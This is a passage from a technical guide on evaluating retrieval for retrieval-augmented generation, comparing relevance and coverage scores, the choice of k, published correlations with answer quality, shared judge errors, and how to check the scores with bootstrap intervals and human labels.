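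B's coverage score depends on whether the collection contains a document on splitting the leave. If it does, B has found four of the five available facts, and its coverage is 0.8. If it doesn't, B has found all four available facts, so its coverage is 0.8 measured against what the employee needs but 1.0 measured against what the collection offers. The first figure describes the service the employee gets, and the second is fairer for comparing retrievers.

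## Reading the two scores together and checking them against answers

Relevance and coverage scores can each be high or low, and each of the four combinations has a different likely cause. The table adapts Splunk's published advice for all four and adds a test to run before changing anything.

| Relevance | Coverage | Likely cause | Next test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Retrieval works for these questions | Check the answers for the same facts | Improve the prompt or the generating model |
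| High | Low | The passages repeat each other, or the missing facts rank too low or are not in the collection | Raise k, then search for each missing fact | Larger k, a better reranker, several searches per question, or new documents |
| Low | High | k is too large or the ranking is weak | Delete the irrelevant passages and generate the answer again | Filtering, reranking or a smaller k |
| Low | Low | The search does not match the users' wording, or the text never reached the index | Search for a sentence copied from a relevant document | New embedding model, repaired indexing or rewritten queries |

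Evaluators need a point of comparison to call a score high or low. If only one passage in the collection answers a question, the highest possible precision at k = 5 is 0.2. Comparing the score with that of a second retriever, tested on the same questions, is more useful than using a fixed pass mark.

Retriever A has high relevance but low coverage, and it missed the passage on who qualifies for parental leave. If a larger k brings that passage in, A had ranked it too low. If only a direct search for that fact finds it, the system should split broad questions into several searches.

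Selecting passages for variety might reduce A's repetition, but it can also lower coverage. Ju and colleagues tested a method that penalises a passage for resembling those already chosen. Across three first searches on two data sets, coverage fell in four of the six cases, once from 52.1% to 42.7%. RankFirst, a reranker that sorts by relevance alone, raised coverage in all six.

Retriever B has high coverage, but two of its five passages are useless. Deleting those two and generating the answer again shows whether they harm it. If the answer stays the same, a filter would help little and might remove a needed passage.

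When both scores are low, the needed text may be missing from the index. Muthyam found that with a chunk size of 80, the smallest reported, preprocessing removed the answers to 23 of 500 questions, so no retriever could have found them.

### Raising k

Suppose both retrievers now return ten passages. A's next five include the passages on who qualifies and on notice. Two of B's next five repeat the length and pay of the leave, and the other three are useless.

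| k | Precision of A | Coverage of A | Precision of B | Coverage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Raising k from 5 to 10 improves A's coverage but only adds irrelevant passages to B's results, which still lack the passage on splitting the leave. B has twice A's coverage at k = 5, but at k = 10 their coverage is equal and A has higher precision. Evaluators should therefore compare retrievers at the k the system will use.

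Results differ on how far raising k improves the answers. In Muthyam's tests, the retriever found more sources with each increase up to k = 5, but the answer score peaked at k = 3. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two specialist scientific domains, where answers were best with three and five passages and got worse with more. In *AuthTrace* (2026), which tests retrieval from the collected writings of single authors, precision fell as k rose from 5 to 15, but the answers kept improving.

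*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with k extended to 200, using 50 questions about a collection of 609 articles. With ten retrieved passages, the models' accuracy was 22 to 44 points lower than when they received every needed article along with 20 irrelevant ones. Once the search returned all the needed facts for 90% of the questions, Sonnet 4.5 closed the gap and GPT-5 came within 4 points.

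The number of facts per question probably explains much of the disagreement. Each of Muthyam's questions had one source paragraph, so once the retriever had found it, further passages could only distract. When a question needs several facts, a larger k can keep adding missing ones. Stronger models may also handle irrelevant passages better. A reasonable procedure is to raise k until coverage stops rising, then compare the answers at two or three values of k around that point.

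### The experiment in *Beyond Relevance*

All this advice assumes that better retrieval scores lead to better answers. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel and colleagues tested that assumption with 15 retrieval setups. They ran five initial searches (keyword search, three kinds of neural search, and a combination of the three), each alone and with each of two rerankers.

Four pipelines then generated answers from the results. The simplest searched once with the user's own words, and a second version added two generated queries. Another pipeline generated ten queries, extracted facts from the top five documents for each, and grouped the facts. The most complex looked for gaps in the results and searched again. Each could process up to 50 documents.

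One text collection, NeuCLIR, has more than ten million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian, and 19 paragraph-long report requests, each with a description of the user. The other, from the TREC 2024 RAG track, has 55 short questions, such as why trade-offs matter to the success of a business. The answer score is the share of nuggets that the answer states with a citation to a document containing them. The table shows how strongly the retrieval scores over the top 20 documents correlated with the answer score on individual questions (Pearson's r).

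| Retrieval score | Reports, 1 query | Reports, 3 queries | Reports, 10 queries | Reports, repeated search | Short, 1 query | Short, 3 queries | Short, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-nDCG | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Subtopic recall | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| nDCG (relevance) | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

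For reports, coverage predicted answer quality moderately well, while relevance hardly predicted it at all. For short questions, the two scores predicted it about equally well, probably because one good document can often answer the whole question. The best correlation, 0.56, accounts for only about a third of the variation in answer quality.

The difficulty of the questions may inflate these correlations. Brabant (2026) explains this problem in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, using a test of one company's system on 96 questions. The share of the marked text that the retriever found correlated at 0.35 with human ratings of the answers. RAGChecker's claim recall correlated at almost 0.7, which Brabant considers too high for a measure of retrieval alone. A score that reflected only how easy each question is would also correlate with answer quality, but it couldn't be used to compare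 systems because it would give them all the same result.

The report figures in *Beyond Relevance* come from 285 pairs of scores, but these cover only 19 requests, each run with 15 setups. Both α-nDCG and the answer score use the same list of nuggets, so a request with nuggets that are easy to find will score high on both. Relevance-based nDCG uses separate labels, so it lacks this advantage. Some of the gap between 0.56 and 0.14 may therefore come from the shared list. Correlations calculated within each request would remove this effect, but Samuel and colleagues report none.

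### Averages over all questions

Averaging each setup's scores over all the questions largely removes the effect of question difficulty, because every setup is tested on the same questions. It also matches the usual decision, choosing one retriever for every user. The next table shows the correlations between these averages.

| Retrieval score | Reports, 1 query | Reports, 3 queries | Reports, 10 queries | Reports, repeated search | Short, 1 query | Short, 3 queries | Short, 10 queries |
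|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-nDCG | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Subtopic recall | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| nDCG (relevance) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

At this level, the advantage of coverage mostly disappears. Relevance-based nDCG matches or beats α-nDCG in five of the seven columns, including the one for the simplest report pipeline (0.85 against 0.81). The best predictor of that pipeline's reports was relevance-based nDCG on the other collection, which has short questions, at 0.90. The scores seem to reflect which retrievers are good in general.

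The averages are also uncertain. With 15 setups, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.5 to 0.93, and many of the setups share a component. Keyword search without a reranker scored far below the rest on both retrieval and answers. Without it, recalculating from the published scores gives 0.66 for α-nDCG and 0.74 for relevance. In the column for short questions with three queries, one setup has an answer score of 0.263 while the other 14 lie between 0.512 and 0.620, so that column's low correlations may reflect that one outlier.

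Samuel and colleagues conclude that coverage scores reliably predict how complete answers will be. Their data support this for the simplest pipeline, but they support using relevance scores equally well for choosing a retriever. Coverage scores have a clearer advantage in identifying which reports are likely to have gaps, though the doubt about question difficulty still applies.

### Repeated searches and video

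The correlations for reports fall as pipelines write more of their own queries. The retrieval scores measure the results for the user's original request, but these pipelines base their answers partly or wholly on results from other searches.

The extra searches can make up for a weak retriever. With plain keyword search, answers from the simplest pipeline covered 45% of the nuggets, and answers from the pipeline that wrote ten queries covered 57%. The pipeline that searched repeatedly covered 49% both with plain keyword search and with one of the strongest setups, although subtopic recall was 0.55 with the first and 0.84 with the second. Evaluators of pipelines that run several searches should score all the passages that reach the model, from every query.

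The video test used 57 news events, a collection of 109,000 videos and five retrievers, each run with and without a reranker. The pipeline generated an article from the top ten videos.

| Retriever | Subtopic recall without reranker | With reranker | Answer coverage without reranker (%) | With reranker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.724 | 0.826 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| LanguageBind | 0.634 | 0.754 | 89.2 | 86.6 |
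| Video-ColBERT | 0.634 | 0.734 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| OmniEmbed | 0.721 | 0.778 | 90.9 | 88.6 |
| MMMORRF | 0.724 | 0.785 | 88.0 | 88.2 |

Reranking raised the coverage of the retrieved videos in all five cases, but the coverage of the articles fell in four. Across the ten setups, the two coverage scores had a correlation of −0.54. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model's training data already covered these events, which took place between 2015 and 2023, and that the model drew on it instead of the videos. The articles' factual precision improved with better retrieval, so they conclude that the link between retrieval quality and article quality holds for video too. The coverage results contradict this conclusion and suggest that coverage scores are a poor guide when the training data already contains the answers.

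### The correlations in CRUX

CRUX, which uses a Llama model to judge both contexts and reports by sub-questions, provides a second test. Ju and colleagues created 48 contexts, each with ten passages drawn at random from the top 50 results of three searches. They then correlated several scores for these contexts with the coverage of the reports. Kendall's tau was 0.68 for the contexts' coverage and 0.67 for α-nDCG, compared with 0.58 for recall over passages and 0.56 for nDCG.

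They also ranked their 21 real pipelines with contexts of three sizes. The "ideal size" is the smallest number of passages that their procedure needed to cover every sub-question.

| Data set | Passages | Coverage | α-nDCG | Recall over passages | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUC | Ideal size | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| DUC | 10 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| DUC | 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
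| Multi-News | Ideal size | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Multi-News | 10 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Multi-News | 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Coverage was clearly the better predictor in the shortest contexts, but with 10 or 20 passages on DUC it was worse than both relevance measures. Ju and colleagues suspect that passage position matters more in longer contexts. This could explain why α-nDCG, which accounts for rank, did better than plain coverage in five of the six rows. Subtopic recall is easier to interpret because it is a share of the needed facts, but these results are a reason to report α-nDCG alongside it when the aim is to predict answers.

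Even with perfect retrieval, the reports missed many sub-questions. When the model received passages that together covered every sub-question, its reports covered 64.6% of them on DUC and 61.8% on Multi-News. The reports covered 44.6% and 46.4% with the best real pipelines, and 26.7% and 21.4% with no passages. Better retrieval could have added 15 to 20 points, but the writing step would still have left the reports more than 30 points below the human summaries. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote the reports, and a stronger model would probably miss fewer sub-questions.

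Retrieval also matters more for some questions than for others. von Däniken and colleagues compared answers after successful and failed retrieval, counting only questions that the model attempted. With combined keyword and embedding search, Qwen3.5 9B was right on 68% of HotpotQA questions when it had both needed paragraphs and 46% otherwise. On FEVER, where the model only has to judge whether a claim is true, the figures were 96% and 91%, so a test set like FEVER would show little of the benefit of a better retriever. For short questions in general, UDCG's average correlation of 0.64 with answer quality remains the best evidence for a relevance score.

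### Shared errors

A correlation can be too high if the same model judges both the passages and the answers. Suppose the judge misses the notice rule because the policy calls it "lead time". It marks the fact as missing from both retriever B's context and an answer that copies the phrase. Both scores wrongly fall from 4/5 to 3/5, so they agree because of a shared error.

In *Beyond Relevance*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers in every text pipeline. For the short questions, it also labelled which documents contained which nuggets. The report collection came with its own labels, so its results are less exposed to this problem. In CRUX, Llama models wrote the sub-questions and reports, and judged the passages and reports.

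Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example of how much this might matter in *DoGMaTiQ*. They used automatically generated lists of nuggets to rank 59 report-writing systems on 16 topics. Ten of the systems used Llama to build reports around nuggets. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the lists, the ranking agreed with one based on human-written lists at a tau of 0.734. When Llama wrote them, tau was only 0.319, and those ten systems' scores were much too high.

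Poorer nuggets may also have contributed, since Li and colleagues found the Llama lists less suited to the particular user. Both rankings had a tau of 0.505 against fully human scoring. The Llama lists did worse only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems (0.287 against 0.383).

Retrieval scores can have the same problem when language models both rank and judge. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* compared LLM rerankers with an ideal order based on human labels. On TREC 2019 data, the ideal order had an nDCG of 0.892 by the human labels, and the best reranker had 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, the ideal order had 0.864 and the reranker had 0.947. Part of this reversal is unsurprising, because the ideal order was based on the human labels and so scores well by them. Still, an evaluator who relied on this judge would have concluded that the reranker had nothing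 left to improve.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) also provides evidence that using the same model to write and judge answers does little harm when the judge only has to compare an answer with its source. Selvam and Ghosh changed one fact in the passages for each of 275 questions and had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write answers from them. The same three models then checked every answer against the original passages. A model caught the planted errors in its own answers almost as often as the other two did, with a difference of −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7). However, the judges were looking for false statements, while coverage measures omissions, so the result doesn't show whether a model overlooks omissions in its own answers.

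Shared error is most worrying when a model decides which facts count, and less so when it checks a stated fact against a text. The evaluator should use one model family to write the list of facts and another to write the answers. Using different judges for the passages and the answers also makes the same mistake less likely to affect both scores.

### Checking the scores on one's own system

Published correlations vary so much with the questions and the pipeline that evaluators need to check their own system. The check needs at least two versions of the system that differ only in retrieval, for instance in k or the reranker. Brabant points out that a check on a single version can't separate good retrieval from easy questions. The versions should resemble the ones the team is choosing between, because including a very weak retriever can produce a high correlation by itself.

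Both versions should answer the same questions, because comparing them question by question reduces the uncertainty in the difference. Suppose coverage has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions in both versions, and the two versions' scores correlate at 0.7. With 200 shared questions, the 95% interval for the difference in average coverage is about ±0.03. With a separate set of 200 questions for each version, it is about ±0.06, and each version would need about 670 questions to reach ±0.03.

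Much smaller samples can be enough to rank very different systems. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that ten topics are enough for a good ranking. Their own results on 16 topics agree, although scores on single topics vary widely. Two versions of the same system usually differ by much less. Suppose the new version is right and the old one wrong on 26 of 200 questions, and the reverse on 14. The gain is 6 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 12, so the new version may be no better.

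The bootstrap, a resampling method, gives a confidence interval for almost any score. A program draws 200 questions at random from the test set of 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the difference between the two systems' scores. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Results for a question and its reworded versions have to stay together in each draw because they aren't independent. With this method, *AuthTrace* found that leads of 5.6 and 7.1 points between systems were statistically significant but a lead of 2.0 points was not.

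To test whether a retrieval score predicts answer quality, the evaluator correlates the two across versions for each question, then averages the correlations. With only two versions, it is simpler to count how often the version with higher coverage also gives the better answer. If coverage differs on 90 questions and answer quality differs on 81 of those, 63 matches would be 78%, with an interval of about ±9 points. Repeating the calculation with precision shows which score predicts answer quality better. *AuthTrace* found a correlation with the answer score of 0.96 for evidence recall and −0.39 for evidence precision, though the interval for precision includes zero.

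People should label a random subset, such as 100 questions with the contexts and answers from two versions, without knowing which version produced each one. Two people should rate at least some of the same answers. Brabant's two raters had a correlation of 0.85, which is a rough upper limit for an automatic score.

The subset is needed because judges can accept far too many wrong answers. In tests by von Däniken and colleagues, GPT-4o mini accepted 32% to 43% of the wrong HotpotQA answers and estimated a success rate of 52% to 57%, compared with 21% when the answers were checked against the reference answers. The reference check required an exact match, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been correct but worded differently. A person can find out how many by reading the cases where the judge and the reference disagree.

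When labelling time is short, which labels to collect depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Von Däniken and colleagues found that, for estimating the share of correct answers, labelling only the answers helped almost as much as labelling both answers and retrieval, while labelling only retrieval hardly helped. Testing whether coverage predicts correct answers requires labels on both retrieval and answers for the same questions.

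Two extra runs help explain a weak correlation. In the first, the model answers without any passages. If it gets most of the facts right, as probably happened in the video test, the questions are too well known to show the effect of retrieval. In the second, the model answers from a context that people have checked for completeness. If its answers still omit many facts, the model or its prompt is limiting the result, and a better retriever can achieve only part of the possible improvement.
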